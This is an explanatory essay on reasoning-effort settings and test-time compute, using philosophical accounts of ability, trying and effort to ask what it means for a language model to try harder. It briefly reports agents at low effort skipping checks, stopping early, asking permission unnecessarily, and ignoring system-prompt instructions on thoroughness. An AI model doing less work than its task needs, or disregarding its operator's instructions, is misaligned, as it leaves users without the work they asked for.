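# Reasoning effort and test-time compute as measures of how hard a language model tries

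## What would it mean for a language model to try harder?

Reasoning effort is the amount of work a language model does on a request before it answers. Developers offer it as a setting, with levels such as low, medium, high or max. Researchers also estimate it by measuring the length of the reasoning a model writes or the time it works on a task. A related term, test-time compute, means the computation used to run a model rather than to train it.

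These measures matter for judging what a language model can do, because many philosophers explain an ability by what its owner would do if they tried. On that view, failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model made little effort than if it tried hard. It is less clear whether degrees of effort mean anything definite for a language model.

### Tokens, working and limits

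A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units the size of a word or part of a word. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes the core of such a model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Separate software, the inference procedure, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It usually does the conversion with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where z_i is the score of token i and T, the temperature, is a number the operator chooses. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives the first a probability of about 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 raises that to about 0.88. The new token is added to the end of the list, and the function runs again. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends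 its output or something outside the model stops it. Most models also have a context window, a fixed maximum length for the list.

Within a single run, a model can do more work on a problem only by writing more tokens, because each new token adds one more pass through the model. Developers therefore train reasoning models to write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer and, in longer jobs, between actions. The chain of thought accounts for much of the test-time compute in a typical run, although an operator can also use more compute by running several attempts in parallel and choosing among the results.

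A hard cap is a limit on tokens, actions or time that cuts the model off when the run reaches it, whether or not the model has finished. This is called truncation. A stated budget is a limit that the operator tells the model about, whether or not anyone enforces it. When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, the software around it is called the harness. The harness supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and controls when a run ends. An effort setting is a different kind of control that lets the user ask for more or less work, though how much of the allowance gets used still depends on what the model writes.

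### Ability and trying

The conditional analysis of ability holds that an agent can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) traces the idea to David Hume and G. E. Moore, who both wanted to show that a person might have been able to act otherwise even in a deterministic world. Moore's version considered what the person would have done if she had chosen to. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) recounts that critics soon objected that people do many things without first choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something within their power and fail. By the 1960s, defenders of the analysis had largely replaced "choose" with "try", partly because trying need not be a separate mental event that comes before the act. Kittle takes as representative Brian O'Shaughnessy's account, on which to try is to do, on purpose,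 whatever one believes the act requires, provided circumstances are favorable.

This matters for testing, because a pupil who hands in a blank arithmetic paper out of boredom has shown very little about her arithmetic. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other reasons not to infer a missing capability from one failed item, including unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading off the answer. It defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items. Testing over groups averages out noise, but it doesn't help with a model that never tries at a certain kind of task, because that model will consistently fail the whole group.

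The standard counterexample to the simple analysis is Keith Lehrer's from 1968. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot bring himself to take a piece from a bowl. He would succeed if he tried, so the analysis implies that he is able to take one, though he seems not to be. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) gives a counterexample in the other direction, adapted from J. L. Austin. A skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, and it can still be true that he was able to make it. The analysis also fails for things that people spoil by trying to do them. The paper proposes instead that someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. The golfer aimed to the left of a tree and a gust took the ball, but he could have aimed to the right, which would have worked. Taking the candy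 is not practically available to Larry.

Kittle argues that the repair does not escape Lehrer's objection, and Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, argue that the best recent accounts of this sort assume the ability to perform basic actions, which an explanation of ability should not do. These disputes matter more for free will than for testing, because a tester needs a guide to which failures count and can accept a definition that gives wrong answers about phobias. But a case like Larry's also arises for language models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin consider an imaginary model on which this training has worked perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, although it may be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem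 and note that they could adopt the repair by Mandelkern et al.

### A definition for models

Under Harding and Sharadin's own definition, the tester must first settle what counts as doing the task by choosing a range of test questions and a condition for success on each. The tester must also fix the background conditions, meaning everything about the set-up other than the model's core function, including the wording of the prompt, the conversion of text into tokens, the inference procedure, and any filters on inputs or outputs. A model then has the ability if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it is reliably true across the questions that, if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, the output succeeds. They say the model is "trying" to do the task when its output is best explained this way. Trying in this sense involves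 no will or feelings, and they add that their definition doesn't depend on whether it really deserves the name.

The definition requires reliability because a program that draws tokens at random will occasionally produce any given answer by fluke, and nobody would credit it with an ability for that. It includes the phrase "some set of background conditions" because performance varies greatly with the prompt and the sampling method, while the underlying ability presumably does not. The clause about trying rules out coincidental success. Harding and Sharadin's character Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but his score is no evidence that he can spot a forgery, because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels.

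The coincidence problem also arises in a simple form for language models. When a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57, it appears to be adding. A model following an instruction to output 57 whatever the question would give the same answer, and a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might give it by chance. The output is the correct sum in all three cases, but only the first is evidence that the model can add.

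Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test to tell these cases apart. The model's output must change when the tester changes something in the input that is relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If the model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 will change its answer from 57 to 58, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" will leave it at 57. The model instructed to output 57 fails the first condition because it still gives 57 when the sum is 58. The model instructed to pick a random number fails the second because changing "+" to "plus" will probably produce a different number. The tester can also check directly whether the first model is only repeating a number from its instructions. If it is, putting 61 in the instructions should produce 61, and changing "output" to "say" should make no difference.

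A model can pass this test and still be wrong. Imagine one that always gives a sum one too low: 56 for 23 + 34, 57 for 24 + 34, and 56 again when the tester rewords the first question. Its answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so it is trying to add, even though it fails. The definition is useful because it separates trying from succeeding. Suppose a model tries on 60 per cent of the items in a test, succeeds on 90 per cent of those, and gets nothing right otherwise. It scores 54 per cent, the same as a model that tries every time and succeeds a little over half the time. On the conditional analysis, the first model is much more able because it succeeds more often when it tries. The testing protocol that Harding and Sharadin build on their definition excludes the items on which a model did not try.

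They acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish two activities that would always produce the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly every change to the input is relevant, so the second condition has almost nothing to test. Behaviour also never fully settles which explanation is best, so they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look at a model's internal computation. Hard problems raise another difficulty. A model working on a problem it can barely solve may give different answers when the tester rewords the question, and the second condition then groups a genuine but unreliable attempt with answering a random number between 50 and 60. The behavioural test works best on tasks that are either easy for a model or beyond its ability, but reasoning models draw most attention for their work on tasks in between.

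### What the definition leaves open

On this account, trying is all or nothing, because an output either is or is not best explained as directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin come closest to a scale when they write that training with human feedback, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people prefer, changes the degree to which it tries at harmful tasks. But they go on to describe a change in likelihood, with the model making the attempt in far fewer settings. A scale based on likelihood would rate a model that makes a one-line guess nine times in ten above a model that makes the attempt one time in ten but then writes ten pages. People who say that someone should try harder usually mean that they should put more effort into an attempt, as the second model does.

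Their treatment of chain of thought suggests the same conclusion. When they wrote, users commonly prompted models to show their working. Harding and Sharadin contrast this with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt opens with some solved examples. On their view, the examples help get the model to try at the right task, while chain-of-thought prompting doesn't affect the trying but makes success more likely if the model tries. So the working counts as an aid to the attempt, as a better lamp would be for Kevin with his vases.

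For a prompt that the tester writes, this is reasonable. Reasoning models complicate it, because the tester no longer supplies the length of the working. In Kevin's test, Harding and Sharadin count the lighting and the time he has with each vase as background conditions. But how much of that time he uses is a fact about Kevin, which a trying clause that admits only yes or no cannot record. They also count the inference procedure as a background condition. An effort setting would seem to be one too, since by their rule a feature belongs to the model only if it stays fixed across all evaluations, and otherwise belongs to the conditions. Runs on "low" and "high" are then the same model in two situations. Because the definition asks only for some set of conditions in which the model succeeds when it tries, the better run determines what the model can do.

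Mandelkern and his co-authors suggest in passing how an all-or-nothing notion of trying could allow for degrees. In their example, the basketball player Stephen Curry loses focus and misses a shot he could have made. He tried to make the shot, but he may not have tried to perform the highly specific and taxing action that would have made it, with a particular arc and spin from that position, so his coach might complain, "You're not really trying!" Similarly, a language model may be trying to solve a long problem without trying to check each case in it. Trying harder would mean taking on more of the demanding parts of a task. A tester could look for this part by part, for instance by planting an error in the fourth step of a derivation and seeing whether the output changes. This would roughly rank attempts by thoroughness, but it would not produce a numerical measure of effort.

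### Ability, opportunity and the bubble-wrapped vase

Austin distinguished three meanings of "he can": the man has the ability, whether or not he has the opportunity; he has the opportunity, whether or not he has the ability; or he has both and can do it here and now. In one of Kittle's examples, "He could have smashed that lob, if he'd been any good at the smash," the player has the opportunity but lacks the skill. In another, a strong swimmer named Ben is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. He has the ability to swim but not the opportunity.

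Philosophers call the two senses general and specific ability. Mandelkern and his co-authors illustrate them with a vase that I can break by dropping it. If someone wraps the vase in bubble wrap that I can't currently remove, I keep my general ability to break it but lose the specific ability to break it now. On their analysis, having a general ability amounts to having the specific ability in enough normal situations, and vases are not normally wrapped in bubble wrap. Schwarz, a philosopher who discussed the proposal on his blog, doubts that this explains where the general reading comes from. He points out that it is not feasible for him to play the piano in a cell without one, and that "feasible" seems to have no general reading, although the proposal implies that it should. Most parties to the debate accept the distinction itself.

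Harding and Sharadin apply the vase example to content filters. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output before it reached the user, the deployed system would lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model inside would retain it. A hard cap on tokens works in much the same way. If a model needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and the harness allows only 2,000, the model cannot solve the problem in that harness but still has the ability to solve it.

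The analogy is weaker on what counts as "normal". People know what an ordinary vase is like. In another example from *Agentive Modals*, George can make great ratatouille, and the normal situations for judging him are those in which he has the ingredients and the tools. But nobody has settled what a normal token allowance is for a reasoning model, and the allowance can vary by orders of magnitude between deployments. One response is to specify the allowance in the claim. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models acquire reasoning through reinforcement learning, sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them under a computational budget. Tasks with a probability of practically zero are out of reach, those above a chosen threshold are reliably solvable, and the rest, where results vary from run to run, form the frontier of learning. This definition makes opportunity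 part of capability, so what the model could do with a larger budget is a different capability. Harding and Sharadin's definition instead lets the tester search for the most favourable conditions. A dispute over whether a model "can" solve a problem may therefore arise because the two sides are using different definitions.

### Two accounts of effort

Massin (2017), in *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, complains that philosophers and psychologists have long used the word "effort" without defining it, and *A Hitchhiker’s guide to physical and cognitive effort* still finds no overarching consensus on what effort is or how to measure it. Massin thinks efforts are probably a kind of trying, so that every effort is a trying but some tryings are effortless, such as trying to cause a draught by leaving the window open. A language model that answers a simple sum in a single token would be trying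 in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but with hardly any effort.

Massin finds four conceptions of effort in the literature and dismisses two. The first treats effort as a raw feeling, like nausea. Massin objects that effort is something people make rather than merely have, and that, unlike a feeling, it has a goal it can reach or miss. The second, from research on bodily movement, holds that the feeling of effort comes from a mismatch between the brain's commands to the muscles and the signals that come back. Massin objects that this mismatch tracks success and failure, whereas strenuous efforts sometimes fail and slight ones sometimes succeed. The same objection applies to language models, because whether a model got the answer doesn't show how much work it did.

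Massin takes two accounts of effort seriously. On the resource account, making an effort means spending some limited resource, such as energy or attention, in pursuit of a goal, and the intensity of the effort is the amount spent. Its proponents disagree about what sets that amount. Proposals include how much the agent wants the goal, how difficult the task is, and the value of what the agent gives up by not doing something else. On the force account, making an effort means purposely exerting a force against something that resists, and only the part of the force that meets resistance counts toward the effort's intensity. Massin borrows an example from Descartes, in which bodies always draw back as fast as our hands approach them, so we could push as much as we liked without ever making an effort. He argues that the two accounts pick out the same efforts, just as the force and energy formulations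 of classical mechanics describe the same motions, and that force is the more basic notion.

The resource account fits language models easily, because tokens are limited, get used up during a run, and can be counted. The force account is harder to apply, since it is not obvious what in a language model would count as a force, but it makes a distinction that a token count misses. If a model writes 10,000 tokens on a sum it had right after twenty, its effort is large by token count. On the force account, the remaining 9,980 tokens took no effort because they met no resistance. If Massin is right that the two accounts agree, then raw tokens are the wrong resource to count, and the right one would be something like tokens that help solve the problem. Counting those would require first judging which parts of the working mattered.

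### Effort, difficulty, skill and opportunity

A proxy for effort is something we can observe, such as a token count, used in place of effort because nobody can observe effort directly. A useful proxy must distinguish effort from three other things that affect the same measurement.

Effort is easy to confuse with difficulty because people tend to push harder on heavier objects. The psychologists Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) define demand, or difficulty, as a property of the stimulus, like the weight of an object somebody has to push, and effort as the labour the organism actually engages in. A person can push a heavy object only lightly, and not every difficult task calls for much effort. In an example Massin takes from the psychological literature, hitting a bullseye is difficult in the sense that the chance of success is low, but it is not clearly effortful.

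The second is skill, or how much a given amount of effort achieves. A strong player may put less effort into a position than a weak one and still play it better, so low effort can be a sign of mastery. The third is opportunity, which for a language model covers the tokens, time, actions, tools and memory available to it. Opportunity limits how much effort the model can make but doesn't determine how much it does make.

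Suppose that a model writes 12,000 tokens on one problem and 3,000 on another. The first problem may have been harder, or the model may have been less skilled at that kind of problem and needed a longer route. The harness may have capped the second run at 3,000 tokens. Or the model may have given up on the second problem before reaching its token limit or finding an answer. Only in the last case did the model use fewer tokens because it tried less hard, and the token counts alone can't distinguish the four cases. A tester can check the effect of the cap by changing it. Difficulty and skill are harder to separate, because the usual evidence that a problem is hard is that able solvers fail at it or take a long time to solve it.

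## What does a reasoning-effort setting change?

An effort setting seems to avoid the problem with token counts, because a tester can raise it while keeping the model and the problem the same, then see whether the answers improve. The meaning of the result depends on what the setting does during a run, and developers' documents describe it as something close to an instruction to the model.

### An instruction that the model has learned to follow

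According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers from the GPT-5.5 generation, the setting "guides the model on how much to think". The levels depend on the model and can include none, minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh. At any level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and the total can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

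Anthropic's *Effort*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At the lower levels Claude still works through problems that are hard enough, but at less length. The setting applies to every token the model writes, including replies and tool calls as well as the chain of thought. An agent on a low level tends to make fewer tool calls and to act without first explaining a plan. In some recent models the setting has only a weak effect on replies, and Anthropic warns that it barely changes their length on Claude Fable 5.2.

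*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how the effort level affects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Hallie works on. The level affects how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a long task before checking in with the user. At low effort, it tends to ask for more context rather than use tokens to find it.

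A single word can do this because the model was trained to respond to it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how this works in two OpenAI models that anyone can download. The developer puts a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message. OpenAI trained the models to support three levels, and a higher level makes the chain of thought longer on average. Hallie gives the same account of Claude. The level is one more input alongside the prompt, and training has already stored the model's response to it in the weights, the numbers that training set.

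An example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* shows that the effort level is part of the prompt. To save money, a provider can store the processed opening of a prompt and reuse it when the next request opens the same way. In the example, a second request reuses 3,546 stored tokens. A third request in the same conversation changes the effort level from high to medium and reuses none, because the opening no longer matches.

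Ordinary words in a prompt work the same way as the setting. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message when a particular request needs more reasoning. The setting and the prompt can therefore conflict. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, reports a case from FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents. Its system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to reason thoroughly and specified when and how to search the web. The model effectively ignored these instructions at low effort and followed them at medium. Mühlbacher gives no counts, so the report is an anecdote, but it fits the idea that trying harder means taking on more of the demanding parts of a task. At low effort, the model was still trying to answer the research question but not to do the cross-checking.

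### The setting and the hard cap

The hard cap on tokens, which Anthropic calls max_tokens and OpenAI calls max_output_tokens, covers both the chain of thought and the reply. Hallie calls it a blunt instrument and contrasts it with a task budget, a kind of stated budget that Anthropic has trained the model to respect by wrapping up its work near the limit.

OpenAI warns that a model may reach its token cap while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the tokens but gets no visible answer. It recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Both companies' software labels truncated responses, so a tester can tell them apart from short responses that the model finished. No comparable label shows whether a low effort setting shortened an answer or the question needed only a brief one.

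The two controls also interact, because a model on a higher level is more likely to run into its cap. When responses are truncated, Anthropic suggests raising the cap or lowering the effort, depending on whether the responses needed the reasoning. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflict between agents that use computers, shows what happens when a tester does neither. Going from low to high effort significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate fell from 13.5 per cent to 3.0 per cent. It used up its steps in repetitive loops of reasoning, and hit the cap of 20 steps in 91.9 per cent of the rounds it failed. This result applies to high effort under that cap, and might have been different with more steps.

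Some tasks limit how long a model can usefully think. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests models as players of League of Legends, a video game that doesn't pause while a player thinks. Every model did best, or tied for best, at low effort. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. The counts are small, and the study did not isolate the effect of delay from other effects of the setting. Still, delay is an obvious possible cause, and if it was responsible, the extra reasoning left the model less time to act.

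### Levels are not units

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic states that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 are "calibrated differently" from those of Claude Sonnet 5, and it advises customers to test all the levels again when they change models. It describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. The default level, used when a request doesn't name one, also changed from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Claude Opus 5.5.

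In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says it sets effort levels by picking points along a curve that relates test-time compute to output quality, to give people the best range of options. Each level is therefore a product decision about cost and speed, and nothing in the procedure would make "high" on two models mean the same share of what each could do.

Other developers offer fewer distinct effort levels than they name. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that do data work for large companies, reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max treat extra-high as high. GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, so results reported for it at low effort were produced at high effort.

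Token use differs widely between settings. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, tested six models in 21 combinations of model and effort level on a task that depended on the meaning of the word "previous". Over 600 trials, GPT-5.2 at xhigh averaged about 7,700 reasoning tokens per trial. Gemini 3 Flash at medium averaged 1,100 and scored almost as well. Gemini 3 Pro at low scored higher than both, at roughly 5 per cent of GPT-5.2's cost. Ekekezie cautions that levels with the same name are not comparable across models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each use "low" for a different amount of computation.

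Even within one model, the effort level is a poor guide to how much reasoning a particular answer will contain. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased outputs, found that gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 24 reasoning tokens at low and 86 at medium. The median at low was zero, so at least half of the responses contained no chain of thought. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on forced-choice questions, with 720 runs at each effort level. Visible reasoning appeared in none of the runs at low or medium, 3.3 per cent at high and 21.8 per cent at max. Anthropic describes high as a level at which Claude almost always thinks, and max as one at which it always does. Those descriptions may be fair for the work that customers usually send, but here the questions and the rest of the set-up mattered more than the level. When the researchers asked in Korean and set the thinking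 option explicitly, the same model reasoned in 68.3 per cent of runs.

### What each step up buys

More effort usually improves results, though not always, and it uses more compute. The table shows mean scores from *Argo-Bench* for six models. Each row includes only the tasks that the model completed at every effort level it offers, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
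|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | same as high |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | same as high |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | same as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The OpenAI and Claude models in this test gain at every step. Astra's largest gain, nearly 12 points, comes from the first step. Three of the other four models gain little or nothing beyond medium. The fourth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, does slightly worse at high than at low, then recovers at its maximum.

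Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, weigh such gains against the tokens they cost. Their measure, the Token Economy Score, compares a model that reasons (r) with a baseline that does not (b):

TES = (Acc_r − Acc_b) / (Tok_r / Tok_b)

Here Acc is accuracy in per cent and Tok is the average number of tokens generated. A gain of five percentage points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1, which they treat as breaking even. They acknowledge that this break-even point is a convention, and a hospital might well value a percentage point differently from a chatbot company.

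By this measure, the type of task matters more than its difficulty. Reasoning scores highest where each step constrains the next, as in AIME 2025's competition mathematics or LiveCodeBench's programming problems. It scores low on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact cannot recover it by thinking longer. The score also falls as effort rises, even where accuracy improves. Going from medium to xhigh raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.3 points on AIME, for a score of 1.02, and by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, for a score of 0.26. If Wani and colleagues applied the same formula to this step, xhigh used a little over twice as many tokens as medium on AIME and nearly six times as many on MMLU-Pro.

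In two cases, accuracy fell at a higher effort level. GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench between medium and xhigh, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points between high and max on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Wani and colleagues interpret these drops as signs of overthinking. The evidence for that is thin, because 1.7 points on 198 questions is a difference of three or four answers, and they leave per-problem uncertainty estimates to future work. The gain on AIME calls for the same caution, because AIME has only 30 problems.

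Ekekezie tested directly whether raising the effort level can lower accuracy. Of 15 steps between neighbouring levels, three lowered it, none by a statistically significant amount. Some gains were large. On a measure where answering without regard to the question scores 0.5, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with no reasoning and 0.942 at xhigh. A tester who had run only the no-reasoning setting would have concluded that the model systematically misunderstood the task. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, scored above 0.94 at both levels tested and gained nothing from the higher one. Because the study used only ten underlying examples, it shows how much the effect of a setting can vary but not how often it does.

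Results for agents are more mixed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher effort for four models across several benchmarks and harnesses. Higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs, a count that includes ties as well as drops. For three of the four models, all Claude models from 2025, the comparison was between high effort and no reasoning, which is a larger change than a step between effort levels.

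Averages hide the effect partly because the benefit is concentrated in the hard items. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b 160 problems about finding the best explanation. On the third that people found hardest, the model got 69.2 per cent right at high effort and 53.8 per cent at low. On the easiest third, high effort gave no significant advantage. The model also tended to write more tokens on the problems that took people longer, and this correlation was about as strong at low effort (0.34) as at high (0.30). So the model's tendency to write more on some problems than on others did not come from the effort level. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which tested both gpt-oss models at all three levels, draws a similar conclusion in its title.

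Lower effort doesn't always save tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents sequences of five tasks. In the harder of two conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished an average of 1.25 tasks at its lowest effort level and 4.90 at its highest, while its token use hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Reasoning before acting reduced the number of failed searches, which also use tokens. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), a planned experiment with 140 valid runs of coding agents, the clearest effect of the setting was on the resources the agents used. Its effect on the quality of their work depended on the metric.

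### The Claude Code default

In spring 2026 Anthropic changed the effort level for many Claude Code users at once, which served as an unplanned test of the setting. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that February with high effort as the default, but some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices that they could change the level, but most stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

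Users described the change as a loss of intelligence, although the model's weights stayed the same. People who judge a model by its output can easily mistake less effort for less ability, even when they can adjust the effort setting with a single command.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports a more detailed complaint, an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude used to read several files before making a change but had begun editing almost straight away, and it more often stopped too early or asked for permission unnecessarily. Hallie and Anthropic's documentation associate these behaviours with lower effort.

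Two other changes in the same weeks limit what the episode can show. On 26 March Anthropic released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Then on 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a test showed that it reduced performance by 3 per cent. The bug therefore overlapped with the last twelve days or so of the medium default and persisted after the default went back up, and the instruction affected the period that would otherwise have served as the comparison. That leaves only about three weeks of the lower default, in March, and a few days of the higher default,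 in mid-April, unaffected by either problem.

The behaviour in Laurenzo's analysis also began to change in late February, before the default did. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread part of the data because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning to users. One critic, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, still found the work sloppy with the effort set to max, which the change in default cannot explain. Anthropic had also announced the change within the program, so some users knew about it when they judged the results. The company's own tests, which found a small loss at medium effort, are better evidence of the setting's effect. The complaints mainly show that a loss that looks small on average can matter a good deal to people with hard tasks.

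### Asking for effort and measuring it

An effort level is a request that the user or developer makes before the model has read the problem, and it stays the same whether the model then writes thousands of tokens or none. At the max setting, Claude Opus 5 answered nearly four in five forced-choice questions with no visible reasoning. Those answers shouldn't be counted as cases of maximum effort, but it would also be unfair to call them lazy, because the questions may not have needed any working. Anthropic describes max as having no constraints on token use, so the model is allowed to work at length, but how much it does depends on its training and the problem.

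The setting is a request, but it usually has some effect, which makes it useful to a tester. If a model fails at low effort and succeeds reliably at high effort on the same problems with the same cap, too little work is a good explanation for the failure. If it fails at both levels, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or may have treated the higher level much like the lower one. For such cases, Hallie proposes the question "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" She answers it from the record of the run. If the model skipped files or didn't run tests, she takes this as a sign of too little effort and recommends a higher level. If the model had everything it needed, clearly tried and was still wrong, she recommends a more capable model.

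Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. The model may still be trying to do the job as specified, and fairly successfully, because it has learned to do less when someone sets the level to low. A pupil whose teacher wants a quick estimate is likewise right not to do the long division. The same omissions would seem like a lack of trying in a person who made them unprompted.

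## Does a longer chain of thought mean more effort?

The length of a model's chain of thought seems like a better proxy for effort than the effort level someone requested, because it reflects what the model actually did. Psychologists who study test-takers have long used a similar proxy, the time a person spends on a question, but they deliberately use it narrowly.

### Response time as a sign of effort in people

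Some people don't try properly on a test when nothing is at stake. In 2005 the psychologists Wise and Kong proposed detecting this with response-time effort. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes it as the share of questions on which a person takes longer than a low threshold. The threshold is typically a second or two at most, which is too short to read the question. A student who clicks through four of 40 questions in under a second each and takes a normal time over the rest has a response-time effort of 0.9. Students with lower values tend to do worse on the test. Wise and Gao later extended the idea to skipped questions and perfunctory written answers. They set the threshold at a tenth of the average time spent on the question, or ten seconds if that is lower.

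Earlier research on timed, high-stakes tests found rapid guesses near the end, but Wise and Kong found them throughout low-stakes tests without time pressure. This helps distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of time. A student who guesses on the last five questions of a timed test may have run out of time, but that can't explain a guess on question 12 of 40 in an untimed test.

Response-time effort does not treat a longer time as more effort. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* separates rapid guessing, where neither the answer nor the time reflects the person's skill, from solution behaviour, where the person works on the question diligently and the time reflects their speed. Someone who takes 90 seconds on a sum that others finish in 45 doesn't get a higher effort score, because they may be slower or may have found the sum harder. The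 measure therefore gives a yes-or-no result for each question, much like Harding and Sharadin's definition of trying, and becomes a scale only when those results are counted across questions.

Difficulty still affects response time. *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* cites a study in which test-takers made less effort on harder questions. A hard question can therefore lengthen response times for people who work on it and shorten them for people who give up, and averaging the two groups hides both effects.

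The threshold does not carry over to language models. A student who clicks within one second hasn't read the question, but a model always processes the whole question before it writes its first token. So even an answer with no chain of thought, the closest equivalent to a one-second click, doesn't prove that the model ignored the task.

### People and models on the same problems

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the length of a model's chain of thought predicts how long people take on the same problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, people and reasoning models worked through many problems of each of seven types. Arithmetic was the easiest type, and the most demanding was the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from example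 pairs and applies it to a new grid. The researchers timed people's responses to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the work.

Within each type, the problems that took people longer also drew more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports an average correlation for the model DeepSeek-R1 of 0.57 within types and 0.97 across them, where 1 would mean that tokens and time rise together in a straight line. The correlation across types is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only seven points, one for each type.

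*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* also found the correlation in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The paper uses these problems because their difficulty doesn't show in the form of the question, which makes it less likely that the model is only responding to surface features, for instance by writing more when it sees more digits. In all three models tested, the correlation grew when the sampling method let the model explore several lines of reasoning.

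Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that this evidence does not show that the reasoning tokens help the model solve the problems. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the seven tasks under five conditions, one of which removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that the model reproduces this pattern without doing more computation when a problem requires it.

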